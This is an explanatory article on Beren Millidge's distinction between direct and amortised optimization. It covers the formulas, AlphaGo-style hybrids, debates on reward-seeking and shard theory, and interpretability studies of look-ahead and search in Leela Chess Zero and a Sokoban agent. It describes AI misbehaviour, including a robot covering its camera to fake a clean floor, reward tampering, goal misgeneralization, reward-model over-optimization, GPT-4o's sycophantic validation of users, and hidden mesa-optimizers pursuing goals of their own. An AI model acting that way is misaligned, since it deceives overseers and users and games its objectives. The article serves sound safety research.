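# Beren Millidge's distinction between direct and amortised optimization

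## What direct and amortised optimization mean

Direct optimization and amortised optimization are two ways for a system to arrive at good answers. A direct optimizer searches for the best answer each time it meets a problem, as a chess program does when it works through possible continuations before every move. An amortised optimizer uses a function learned in training to map problems to answers without searching, as an image classifier does when it labels a photograph. The AI researcher Beren Millidge introduced the terms to AI safety in a blog post, *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (25 September 2022). A longer version, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, followed on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum by 3 January 2023.

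The post addressed two disputes. The first was whether an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward for its actions, tries to get reward once it is trained. The second was whether generative models, such as language models, which learn to reproduce the patterns in a body of data, are likely to turn into agents. Much of the older writing on AI risk, following Eliezer Yudkowsky, pictured an advanced AI as similar to AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that works out at every step which action is expected to bring the most reward. Such an agent does aim for reward. Proponents of shard theory, a research programme on how values form during training, instead pictured a network whose weights were shaped by reward and which afterwards repeats and generalizes the behaviour that was rewarded. Millidge held that each description is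 right about a different kind of optimizer, and he expected amortised systems to be the safer kind.

A policy is a function from situations to actions, or to probabilities over actions. When a neural network serves as the policy, it makes each decision in one forward pass, a single run from input to output through a fixed number of layers, so a hard position gets no more computation than an easy one. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), Millidge's standard example of direct optimization, builds a tree of possible future moves at the moment of decision. It explores the promising branches more thoroughly and builds a larger tree when given more time.

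The two labels describe how a system finds its answers when it is used. Training a network is a search through possible weight settings, and the trained network might also search. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. In Millidge's terms, a mesa-optimizer would be a direct optimizer inside an apparently amortised one. He discussed this possibility in a postscript and thought the networks of 2022 were poorly suited to it.

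### From Bayesian statistics to reinforcement learning

The word "amortised" comes from accounting, where it means spreading a large initial cost over many later periods. Statisticians borrowed it for Bayesian inference, where they want to find the posterior $p(\theta \mid x)$, the probability of each value of an unknown quantity $\theta$ given data $x$. The posterior is usually too hard to compute exactly, so variational inference approximates it with a simpler distribution $q$, such as a bell curve, and adjusts the mean and width of $q$ to bring it as close to the posterior as possible. Statisticians can repeat this adjustment for every data point, or they can train a network that takes in a data point and directly outputs the mean and width. The second approach is called amortised inference, and the variational autoencoder, a generative model that Diederik Kingma and Max Welling published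 in 2013, uses it.

During his doctorate, Millidge applied the distinction to reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge et al., 2020) starts from control as inference, a framework that treats maximizing reward as a probability problem. The framework gives each time step a binary variable $\mathcal{O}$, which equals 1 if the agent acted optimally, and sets the probability of $\mathcal{O}=1$ to $\exp(r/\beta)$. Here $r$ is the reward at that step and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how strongly reward affects the probability. Rewards must be shifted so that none exceeds zero, since a probability cannot exceed 1. The problem is then to infer which actions the agent probably took, given that every step was optimal.

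One way to solve it is to optimize an answer for the situation at hand. The paper's name for this is iterative inference, and Millidge's later term for it was direct optimization:

$$\arg\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{q(\tau;\theta)}\big[\log p(\mathcal{O}=1 \mid \tau)\big] + \mathcal{H}\big(q(a \mid s;\theta)\big)$$

The symbol $\tau$ stands for a trajectory, a sequence of states $s$ and actions $a$, and $q(\tau;\theta)$ for the probability of each trajectory under action choices with parameters $\theta$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The logarithm works out as the total reward along the trajectory divided by $\beta$. $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, which is larger the more evenly the agent spreads its choices. Amortised inference has a slightly different objective:

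$$\arg\max_{\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(\tau)}\big[\log p(\mathcal{O}=1 \mid \tau)\big] + \mathcal{H}\big(q_\phi(a \mid s)\big) \Big]$$

The quantity in the large brackets is the same mixture of reward and entropy, but the maximisation now adjusts $\phi$, the weights of one shared function, and averages over a dataset $D$ of situations. Because the same function has to serve all of them, its answer in any one situation can be worse than the answer a fresh optimization would find there. Statisticians call this shortfall the amortisation gap.

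Millidge and colleagues then combined this distinction with a second one, between algorithms that produce plans (whole sequences of actions) and algorithms that produce policies.

| | Plans | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Cross-entropy method, path-integral control, sequential Monte Carlo | iLQR and other methods from control theory |
| Amortised | (empty) | Policy gradients, Q-learning, soft actor-critic |

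For the current state, the cross-entropy method, for instance, samples many action sequences, keeps those whose reward passes a threshold, and samples again around them. Q-learning trains a function to estimate the future reward of each action and reuses that function for later decisions. Iterative inference can also produce a policy instead of a plan. iLQR does this by building a simplified model of the system around the current state and solving for a policy that works well near that state.

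No established algorithm filled the quadrant for amortised plans, where an algorithm would learn a function from a state directly to a sequence of actions. Millidge and colleagues suggested training one with policy gradients, and compared the result to fixed action patterns in animals, in which a trigger sets off a whole routine. They hoped that such plans would save computation, with computationally intensive planning reserved for the states that need it. But small errors in predicting the future compound quickly, as one commenter on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* points out, so practical planners plan again at every step. A stored routine that ran to its end without revision could not make those corrections.

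### The formulas in the 2022 post

The post states the distinction in the language of variational inference. For direct optimization it gives

$$\theta^*_{\text{direct}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta;x)\,\|\,p(x,\theta)\big)$$

and for amortised optimization

$$\theta^*_{\text{amortized}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p(D)}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta^*, f_\phi(x))\big]$$

In both lines, $x$ is the problem at hand and $\theta$ is the answer, here the parameters of a posterior distribution. $\arg\min$ selects the value that makes the quantity after it smallest. $\mathrm{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log q - \log p$ under $q$. Between two probability distributions, it is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The joint distribution $p(x,\theta)$ gives the probability of the data and the unknown together. In the amortised line, $f_\phi$ is the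 learned function and $\phi$ its weights. The dataset $D$ contains pairs of problems and their known solutions, $(x_1,\theta^*_1), (x_2,\theta^*_2)$ and so on, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the function's output is from the known solution. *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* has $\arg\max$ in both places, which would select the worst answer. A reader queried this, and the forum version now has $\arg\min$.

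Another commenter under the forum version found the mathematics confusing for deeper reasons. Why, to begin with, compare $q$ with the joint distribution when the aim is to match the posterior? This worry has an answer. By the definition of conditional probability, $p(x,\theta) = p(\theta \mid x)\,p(x)$, and so

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(x,\theta)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid x)\big) - \log p(x)$$

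The last term does not contain $q$, so whichever $q$ minimises one divergence also minimises the other. The joint is also more practical, because one can usually compute it, whereas the posterior requires $p(x)$, a sum or integral over every possible $\theta$. The left-hand side is not a true KL divergence, since the joint with $x$ held fixed does not add up to 1 over $\theta$. Practitioners still use it, with the sign reversed, and call it the evidence lower bound. Millidge and colleagues derive the same identity for trajectories in their appendix.

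The complaints about notation are sound. In the direct formula, $\theta$ is both the unknown quantity that $q$ describes and the thing that the minimisation adjusts. The commenter proposed a separate symbol, $\psi$, for the parameters of $q$. The amortised formula has $\theta^*_{\text{amortized}}$ on its left, but minimising over $\phi$ gives weights, and $f_\phi(x)$ must then be evaluated to get the answer to a particular problem. Readers used to machine learning, where $\theta$ usually means a network's weights, will also be confused to see $\theta$ in a dataset. The commenter also asked why the post uses variational inference to define the distinction when its main example is tree search. The link is control as inference, which treats planning as inference about actions, but the post does not explain this.

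The commenter's own version is easier to use. A direct optimizer computes

$$g(x) = \arg\min_{y \in A} L(y)$$

where $g$ is the system, $A$ the set of answers it can explore and $L$ a score to keep low. (The score has to depend on $x$ too, or the system would give every problem the same answer.) An amortised optimizer computes

$$g(x) = f_{\hat\phi}(x), \qquad \hat\phi = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(y, f_\phi(x))\big]$$

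The direct system runs a new minimisation for each $x$ it receives, whereas the amortised system runs its minimisation once, over $\phi$, before $x$ arrives. $L$ also has a different meaning in each line. In the direct case it measures how good an answer is, and in the amortised case it measures how far an answer is from one already supplied.

Millidge sees finding a source for those answers as the main difficulty of amortised optimization. Human labellers provide them for image classifiers, and the next word of the text provides them for language models. Reinforcement learning has no supplied answers. Q-learning instead uses targets built from the function's own later estimates. Policy-gradient methods estimate which change to the weights would raise reward without having a solution, but these estimates are noisy. The 2020 objective covers such methods better than the 2022 formula does,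 because it requires only situations and a way to score what happens in them.

The forum version also considers what would happen with unlimited computing power. A direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem, while an amortised optimizer would reach the best possible estimate of the solutions in its data. A network trained on the games of club chess players would then predict perfectly how club players move.

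### An example with numbers

Suppose a one-player board game has three possible moves per turn, and a planner looks three turns ahead. For each decision, the planner checks $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ outcomes and plays the first move of the best line. Someone then runs it on 10,000 positions, records its choices, and fits a policy to them. Collecting those choices takes 270,000 checks. After that, the policy needs one evaluation per decision, counted here as one check for simplicity.

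After $n$ decisions, the planner has used $27n$ checks and the policy has used $270{,}000 + n$. The policy's total is lower once $26n$ exceeds 270,000, at about 10,400 decisions, not counting the computation needed to fit it. In general, with $N$ training cases and $c$ checks per search, the break-even point is $Nc/(c-1)$ decisions, which is only slightly more than $N$ when $c$ is large. If the planner looked ten turns ahead, it would check 59,049 outcomes per decision. The policy's total would then be lower after 10,001 decisions, but it would require some 590 million checks before its first decision. A harder game would probably also require more than 10,000 examples.

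Suppose next that the scoring rule changes, and red squares, which used to add a point, now subtract one. Once the planner has the new rule, its next search avoids the red squares and still takes 27 checks. The policy keeps heading for them, because its weights were fitted to the results of searches under the old rule and the rule is not one of its inputs. Correcting it requires new solved cases, which take up to another 270,000 checks to produce, and another round of fitting. A planner still using the old rule would also head for the red squares, and a policy trained on many scoring rules, with the current rule as an input, might handle this change without retraining.

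### Hybrid systems

Millidge observed that planning had worked very well in narrow, known domains such as board games, but had struggled when there are many possible states and actions, when chance plays a large part, or when the agent can see only some of the situation. Even in board games, pure search takes a lot of computation. A typical Go position has around 250 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead means considering more than 15 million sequences. Most systems that plan therefore combine the two kinds of optimization. The best-known example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

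AlphaGo's search begins with a learned policy, which gives a probability for each legal move in one forward pass. The search tries the likely moves first. As it descends the tree, it favours moves that the policy rates highly, that have done well so far in the search, or that it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, a second learned function, the value function, estimates the chance of winning from there, so the search does not have to follow the game to its end. The search passes that estimate back up the path, updates the average for every move along it, and starts another descent. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has explored most.

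In the small board game above, a policy that ruled out one move in three and a value function that replaced the final turn would cut the search from 27 outcomes to 4. But the search could then miss the best line, which may begin with the move that the policy ruled out. AlphaGo's search explores unlikely moves less but doesn't rule them out, so it can still find a good one given enough computing time.

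In AlphaGo's successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the search also helps train the policy and value function. The search usually finds better moves than the policy alone would, so training adjusts the policy to match the search's move probabilities and the value function to predict the results of finished games. The improved functions then guide a stronger search, which produces better training targets. The system doesn't need an existing answer key, because direct optimization produces the answers that amortised optimization learns from.

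Millidge and colleagues had given a formula for combining direct and amortised optimization. Their full objective includes a prior over actions, which they normally take to be uniform, and this yields the entropy term. Replacing the uniform prior with the learned policy $q_\phi(a \mid s)$ turns that term into a penalty, $\mathrm{KL}\big(q(a \mid s;\theta)\,\|\,q_\phi(a \mid s)\big)$, for deviating from the policy. The planner then deviates only where the expected gain in reward outweighs the penalty. The formula does not determine how to divide a fixed budget of computation between learning and search, and according to a reply under the forum version, no good model of the best trade-off exists.

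Millidge thought that people are hybrids too. Cognitive scientists study this as model-free and model-based learning, and he read their results as showing that people act almost entirely from learned responses when a task is familiar, when they are not concentrating, or when they are doing several things at once. They can plan when a task is new and difficult and they have energy to spare. People seem to switch between the two modes as the task demands, whereas AlphaGo's designers decided in advance where the learned functions enter the search. Millidge guessed that near-term artificial general intelligence would also be a hybrid, and mostly amortised, because evaluating a learned function takes much less computation than searching, though he said he was highly uncertain about this.

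## Why Millidge expected amortised systems to be safer, and the objections

Millidge's safety argument in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* has five steps:

1. A direct optimizer with enough extra computation can behave in ways arbitrarily unlike its past behaviour.
2. An amortised optimizer depends in new situations on how well its learned function generalizes, so its behaviour is likely to stay close to what it learned in training.
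3. If the training data give little probability to unsafe behaviour, a more accurate model of the data is a safer system. The main remaining risk is misgeneralization, where the system gives dangerous behaviour more probability than the data warrant.
4. Amortised systems improve along power laws, with sharply diminishing returns to computation and data. Developers can therefore forecast their abilities, and sudden jumps are less likely.
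5. Alignment work on such systems should attend to the dataset as well as to the reward function.

In chess, a program that uses MCTS needs only the rules and a great deal of computation to reach any standard of play, and its past games do not limit its next move. An amortised player has to see millions of games first. Millidge thought neural networks almost certainly could not generalize accurately to situations arbitrarily far from their data. He did not regard this as a defect, because a function that models its data perfectly should give little probability to answers far better than any in the data.

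### AIXI, shard theory and reward

An AIXI-like agent of unlimited power finds whatever scores highest. Its designers can control only the reward function, so Millidge thought alignment work on such an agent must focus entirely on making that function safe. Alex Turner, one of the founders of shard theory, had argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward changes a network's weights during training and need not become something the trained network pursues. Millidge accepted this for amortised agents but not for direct optimizers.

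Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point whenever its camera registers a clean floor. A planner that predicts the camera's readings will compare cleaning the floor with covering the lens, and will cover the lens if that scores higher. A policy trained by trial and error doesn't make this comparison. It cleans because cleaning earned points in training, and it will have learned to cover the lens only if it happened to do so in training and earned points for it.

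Millidge therefore thought shard theory depends on a forecast that advanced AI will look more like the model-free agents of 2022, which learn a policy or value function and do not plan, than like AlphaGo or AIXI. He thought the forecast was probably right, because planning in an open-ended world is so hard. He also saw an opportunity in it, since developers might be able to give a general, fuzzy notion of human values to amortised agents, which, like people, have neither fixed utility functions nor unlimited planning ability.

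### Whether learned behaviour stays close to the data

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied under the forum version that anything can be phrased as modelling a distribution, so describing a system that way does not make it benign. Millidge's own earlier work on control as inference supports this. That approach turns maximizing reward into modelling a distribution over actions, and a network that modelled that distribution perfectly would act like an ideal planner. Gao also did not think it helped to shift the problem to the quality of the data. If developers had a dataset showing exactly how a superintelligent system should solve alignment, they could train a network to imitate it, but nobody has that dataset.

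Another commenter defended Millidge by pointing out that his view does rule something out, since he denied that a language model trained on human text could produce a solution to alignment that no human could have written. This defence works for a fixed body of human text, but not for every dataset on which someone might train an amortised system, and Millidge's claim about safety depended on what the data contain.

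Even a low probability of unsafe behaviour may be too high. If one in 100,000 actions in the data is unsafe, a perfect model of the data will act unsafely about ten times in a million decisions. The probability also varies with the situation, and can be far above the average in some cases. Threats are rare in ordinary text but common in ransom notes, so an accurate language model will write threats when the preceding text makes them likely.

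Another reply questioned Millidge's assumption that extra computation goes into modelling a given dataset better. The commenter observed that developers in reinforcement learning mostly use it to gather more experience, and that with unlimited experience the agent would meet every outcome its exploration allows, including the unwanted ones a direct optimizer would find. They then asked whether removing those outcomes from the data would be any easier than removing them from a planner's search. It might be somewhat easier, since developers can inspect data before they deploy a system, while a planner produces a new plan at the moment of decision. But the objection does defeat the idea that amortised systems stay close to human behaviour. AlphaZero's policy learned from the program's own searches, and more computation took it further from the way people play.

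An agent can also stay close to its past behaviour and still be unsafe. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin that earned the reward always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It was still competently doing what it had done in training, but this was no longer what its designers wanted.

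Gao also objected that Millidge had confused how networks at the time generalized with the form of machine learning itself. A system can be amortised in form, as a learned function from inputs to outputs, and still generalize very far, particularly if training has produced a direct optimizer inside it. Gao expected developers to eventually find ways to build models that optimize more, for the same reasons they want to build artificial general intelligence. He saw a "non-trivial chance" that systems without much internal optimization would be good enough to help solve alignment, but would not bet on it. Millidge discussed internal optimizers only in his postscript, where he warned that a hidden direct optimizer could lead people to overestimate a system's safety, but the second and third steps of his argument depend on such optimizers being weak or absent.

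### What scaling laws can predict

Scaling laws relate a model's average error to its size, its data and the computation spent on training it. Suppose error falls with computation $C$ as $C^{-0.1}$. Ten times the computation then cuts the error from 1 to 0.79, and another tenfold increase cuts it to 0.63. Each improvement takes ten times as much computation as the last and is smaller. Millidge inferred from curves of this kind that developers could, at least in theory, characterize how amortised agents behave out of distribution before deploying them.

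One commenter asked why that should follow, since researchers fit these laws to error on data like the training data, and nobody can list, let alone measure, all the other situations a system might meet. The commenter accepted that misgeneralization would decline with scale but saw no way to work out by how much. Millidge did not answer in the thread. The objection seems right, because a law fitted to one distribution can't be used to predict performance on another unless someone also measures how the two are related.

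A system's abilities can also change abruptly while its average error changes smoothly. If a task takes 20 steps and a system gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task in about 12% of attempts. At 98% per step, it completes the task in about 67% of attempts. A forecaster who knew only the average error on single steps could miss the point at which the system became useful or dangerous.

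### Older distinctions, and DragonGod's spectrum

Another reader returned to the thread after four months and wondered why they hadn't compared the post with *Selection vs Control* (2019), by the AI researcher Abram Demski. In Demski's terms, selection means trying out and comparing many candidates, as a search algorithm does, and control means steering a single course through the world, as a thermostat or a guided missile does. These terms overlap largely, but not completely, with Millidge's. A thermostat is a controller that has learned nothing, so it has no training computation to amortise. A robot that replans at every step controls its body by repeated direct optimization.

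The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer is even closer to that of a direct optimizer. One reader found the two almost indistinguishable, in a comment on *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), a restatement by the forum user DragonGod. This is a fair complaint about originality, but Millidge mainly added an account of amortised systems, which perform well without searching, and of how their training data limit them.

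DragonGod called Millidge's post the most important he had read that year, but preferred to treat direct and amortised optimization as two ends of a spectrum, with people and other sophisticated systems somewhere between them. He also thought the limits on planning in complicated environments probably came from computational complexity, so better algorithms would not remove them. Another reader objected that people are good at direct optimization when they want to be, and that MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model of its environment, shows how to build a strong planner out of learned functions. This reader saw amortisation as one of several tools for steering towards outcomes.

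Another reply was more damaging to the safety argument. It described a learner that could choose between a standard search algorithm and something random, keeping whichever fitted the data better. This learner would have learned from data, as an amortised system does, but would then search for every answer. Learning from data therefore does not guarantee that a system's behaviour will stay near that data. Someone defending the distinction in the same thread also granted that an amortised policy can resemble a direct optimizer in training and "diverge arbitrarily far" from it elsewhere. Millidge had described the danger of direct optimizers in nearly the same words, although a direct optimizer diverges because it pursues the objective too well, while an amortised policy diverges because it fails to pursue it.

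A spectrum also has a drawback, which came up when a reader asked where amortised optimization lies between a full optimizer and a quantilizer, a system that chooses at random from the best few per cent of ordinary actions. A reply in the thread placed it on a different axis. How hard a system optimizes is separate from when it does so. For example, a program that picks the better of two candidates is a direct optimizer, but a very mild one.

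### Best-of-n sampling against reinforcement learning

Robert Kirk, a machine learning researcher, proposed a case in which the two kinds of optimization have the same objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, and then train a language model to score well on it. The trained model gives a good answer in a single attempt, so RLHF is amortised. In best-of-$n$ sampling, developers leave the language model unchanged. It writes $n$ answers to each prompt, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This is direct optimization, and it requires extra computation at every use. Kirk noted that the case would match Millidge's definition more closely if developers collected the winning answers and trained a model to imitate them.

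He wanted to know how each method copes with Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once someone optimizes for it. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts. They then optimized against the proxies and recorded what happened to the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized system's outputs and those of the starting model, the gold score followed two different curves:

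$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d)$$

The starting model scores zero. The constants $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ determine the early gains, $\beta$ and $\beta'$ determine the later losses, and all four depend on the reward model. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and falls, while the proxy score may keep rising. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha'/\beta' - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance.

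Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the starting model to achieve a given gain, and Gao and his co-authors warned against using KL divergence to compare how much optimization the two methods had done. At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning had the lower gold score at first but later reached a higher peak. So the two kinds of optimization did behave differently, as Kirk said, but both over-optimized.

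The result fits poorly with Millidge's first two steps, because here the direct optimizer stays closer to familiar behaviour. Best-of-$n$ sampling can only choose among answers that the starting model wrote, and it can raise the probability of any answer at most $n$-fold. An answer that the model gives once in 100,000 attempts will appear at most 16 times in 100,000 with $n = 16$. The divergence is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so reaching a value of 30 would take some 29 trillion samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning has no comparable limit unless developers add one, since each round of training starts from a model that the previous round changed. However, Millidge's claim was about direct optimizers with enough computation, and best-of-$n$ sampling has far too little in practice.

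*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization in amortised systems trained without a separate reward model. It covers methods such as direct preference optimization, which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. ("Direct" here means skipping the reward model, and in Millidge's terms these methods are amortised.) As the models moved away from their starting point, quality deteriorated in much the same way as it does with a separate reward model, often before training had gone through the data once. Nathan Lambert describes a commercial case in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 led the model to validate almost anything users told it, including one user's belief that they were a god and a prophet. OpenAI's metrics for the training run had looked good,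 and the company withdrew the update within days.

These experiments used prompts like those in training. Kirk suggested a companion study of how each method generalizes when the prompts change, but cautioned that researchers cannot tell over-optimization from misgeneralization unless the gold model remains reliable on the new prompts.

### The 2024 exchange with Turner

In March 2024 Turner published *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, in which he again denied that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek reward. Millidge agreed about model-free methods, writing in a comment that they maximize reward only in the sense that language models minimize prediction error, by learning heuristics that happen to do well. But MCTS does maximize reward directly, and he expected AI to develop towards hybrids like AlphaGo. He thought most of the danger lay in these hybrids rather than in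 larger generative models.

Turner answered that AIXI maximizes reward only in theory and would be a bad way to use computation in practice. He would call a planning agent reward-driven if it was effective and most of its optimization came from the search rather than the learned evaluations. He observed that AlphaZero was still extremely good without its search. He also said that direct optimization had not worked at scale in the past, and asked Millidge why that should change.

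AlphaZero supports both of them to some extent. In DeepMind's 2017 tests of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, the network alone was a strong player, with an Elo rating of about 3,055, close to that of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui. Search raised the rating to about 5,185, and the network had also learned its moves from search.

A third participant doubted that the model-free case was as safe as both men assumed. Tampering with the reward signal is nearly always close to the best available policy, so training will strongly reinforce any episode in which an agent does it. If the agent understands how its reward arises and is already somewhat goal-directed, this reinforcement could make it seek reward explicitly. The cleaning robot that covers its lens once by accident could then learn to pursue reward as a goal, in addition to learning the habit of covering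 its lens.

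## Search inside a single forward pass

In his postscript on mesa-optimizers, Millidge reasoned that search may be the best way to find the right answer to some problems, so training could build a search procedure into a network. He thought the main constraint was whether the architecture suited one. Direct optimizers typically need many iterations, but the networks of 2022 had a forward pass of fixed length, no recurrence (no way to run activity through the same layers again) and no support for the branching that tree search requires. He thought this made it "quite challenging" to implement a powerful optimizer inside them, though he said he was pretty uncertain and that his assessment might change as networks grew or their designs improved.

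A search that needs a hundred sequential steps can't fit into a forward pass through 15 layers unless each layer performs several steps. A short search might fit, since ten successive layers could each perform one round of a loop, and a wide network can process several alternatives at once.

One commenter on the forum version thought Millidge was too confident about what direct optimizers require. The commenter argued that the belief that they need recurrence comes mostly from work on graph search, and that nobody really knows what architecture they need. The commenter also took language models' skill at imitating goal-directed people as a sign that something close to search happens within a single forward pass. Imitation is weak evidence for this, since amortisation can reproduce the results of search without searching. The point about architecture is better, and researchers have since tested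 it by examining what trained networks compute.

Their findings meet different standards of evidence:

- Look-ahead: the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one, possibly along a single line of play.
- Search: the network generates several candidates, evaluates them against an objective and chooses among them.
- A goal of the network's own: the search serves an objective represented inside the network, which could differ from the one used in training. A network that meets this standard is a mesa-optimizer.

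For any of these, researchers have to find information about the future in a network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute, and then change the activations to see whether the output changes. They need the second step because the network may not use that information. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes plans that an observer can detect in a language model from plans that affect what the model writes.

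### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines MCTS with learned networks, as AlphaZero does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies its policy network without the search. The network chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers and has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Its developers trained it to match the searches of an earlier version, so it is an amortised optimiser in Millidge's sense. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which helped the researchers find where it stores information about a move.

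They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela could not, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its decision to move the knight.

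The researchers tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, where a moved or added piece changed the best move. Then they ran the original puzzle again, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the correct move becomes much less likely, that square held information the network needed. In layer 10, replacing the activations for the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the correct first move (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other moves) by 1.88 on average. A fall of that size takes a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average.

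Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. Leela, like most language models, is a transformer, a network in which attention heads carry information between positions. One head, L12H12, often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to take a probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's activations as input. It identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

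Together, these results are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead, at least in difficult tactical positions that it solves. They don't establish that Leela searches, because the experiments followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied how far ahead Leela looks and whether it compares lines. The network had some information about the fifth and seventh moves, although the probes became less accurate with distance and the seventh move seemed close to the limit. To test for comparison, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines, between which Leela split its probability about evenly. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other, as one would expect if the network compared the later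 consequences of both.

That is some evidence of search, but only between two lines, and Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and much less in other three-move puzzles. A general search procedure would probably depend less on the type of position.

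Leela can also find the right move and then fail to play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the final output got wrong. Nearly half of these ended in checkmate. They repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles and found that look-ahead still worked. The third move's destination still had an unusually large effect, L12H12 still carried information back from it, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solved. In 63.4% of the puzzles Leela got wrong this way, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the final feed-forward layer could have displaced it.

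Most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to favour safe play. They calculated a shift in the activations that would make it give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and applied it near the end of the pass. Leela then solved 71.7% of the lost puzzles.

The preference for safety therefore probably contributes to the failures, but the steering may not simply have let Leela play answers that look-ahead had already found. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela with the same shift solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before, but failed 129 that it had previously got right. Bold moves are often correct in puzzles, so a general push towards boldness would raise the score even if look-ahead had not found the answers.

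These failures fit Millidge's picture of amortised systems quite well. A direct optimiser plays the move that scores best in its search, whereas in Leela the result of look-ahead is one of several influences, and habits from ordinary games can outweigh it. The training objective did not require those habits in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the lost puzzles, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move.

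### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid and onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, with no planner and no explicit model of the game's rules. The agent solved 97.3% of unseen levels, and solved more of the hard ones when the researchers made it wait a few steps before moving.

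Probes could identify, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. As the network computed, these predicted routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. When a route turned out to be blocked, the agent often switched to another. To check whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short path and a long path, and changed the activations so that the plan followed the long path. The agent then took the long path in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer they changed, compared with about 30% after random changes. Similar changes to a box's planned route worked in 56% to 81% of attempts.

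Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained much of the mechanism by examining the weights of a network with the same design. Some of its activations represent a box leaving a particular square in a particular direction. Learned filters extend each route from one square to the next. Obstacles produce negative values, which the filters spread back along the route until it disappears. If two routes would move a box in different directions from the same square, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes remained active.

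This is much better evidence of search than the chess studies provide, because the researchers could trace how the network builds alternatives, scores them and selects one. Taufeeque and colleagues also call the network an agentic mesa-optimizer, because its internal values differ from the reward. The reward in training deducts 0.1 for every step, but the activations for a route don't reflect its length. The network tends to choose short routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers call this difference benign. The network has a goal of its own only in a weak sense, since its internal values and the reward both favour getting boxes onto targets. A stronger case would be a network that used its planning to pursue something its designers did not want.

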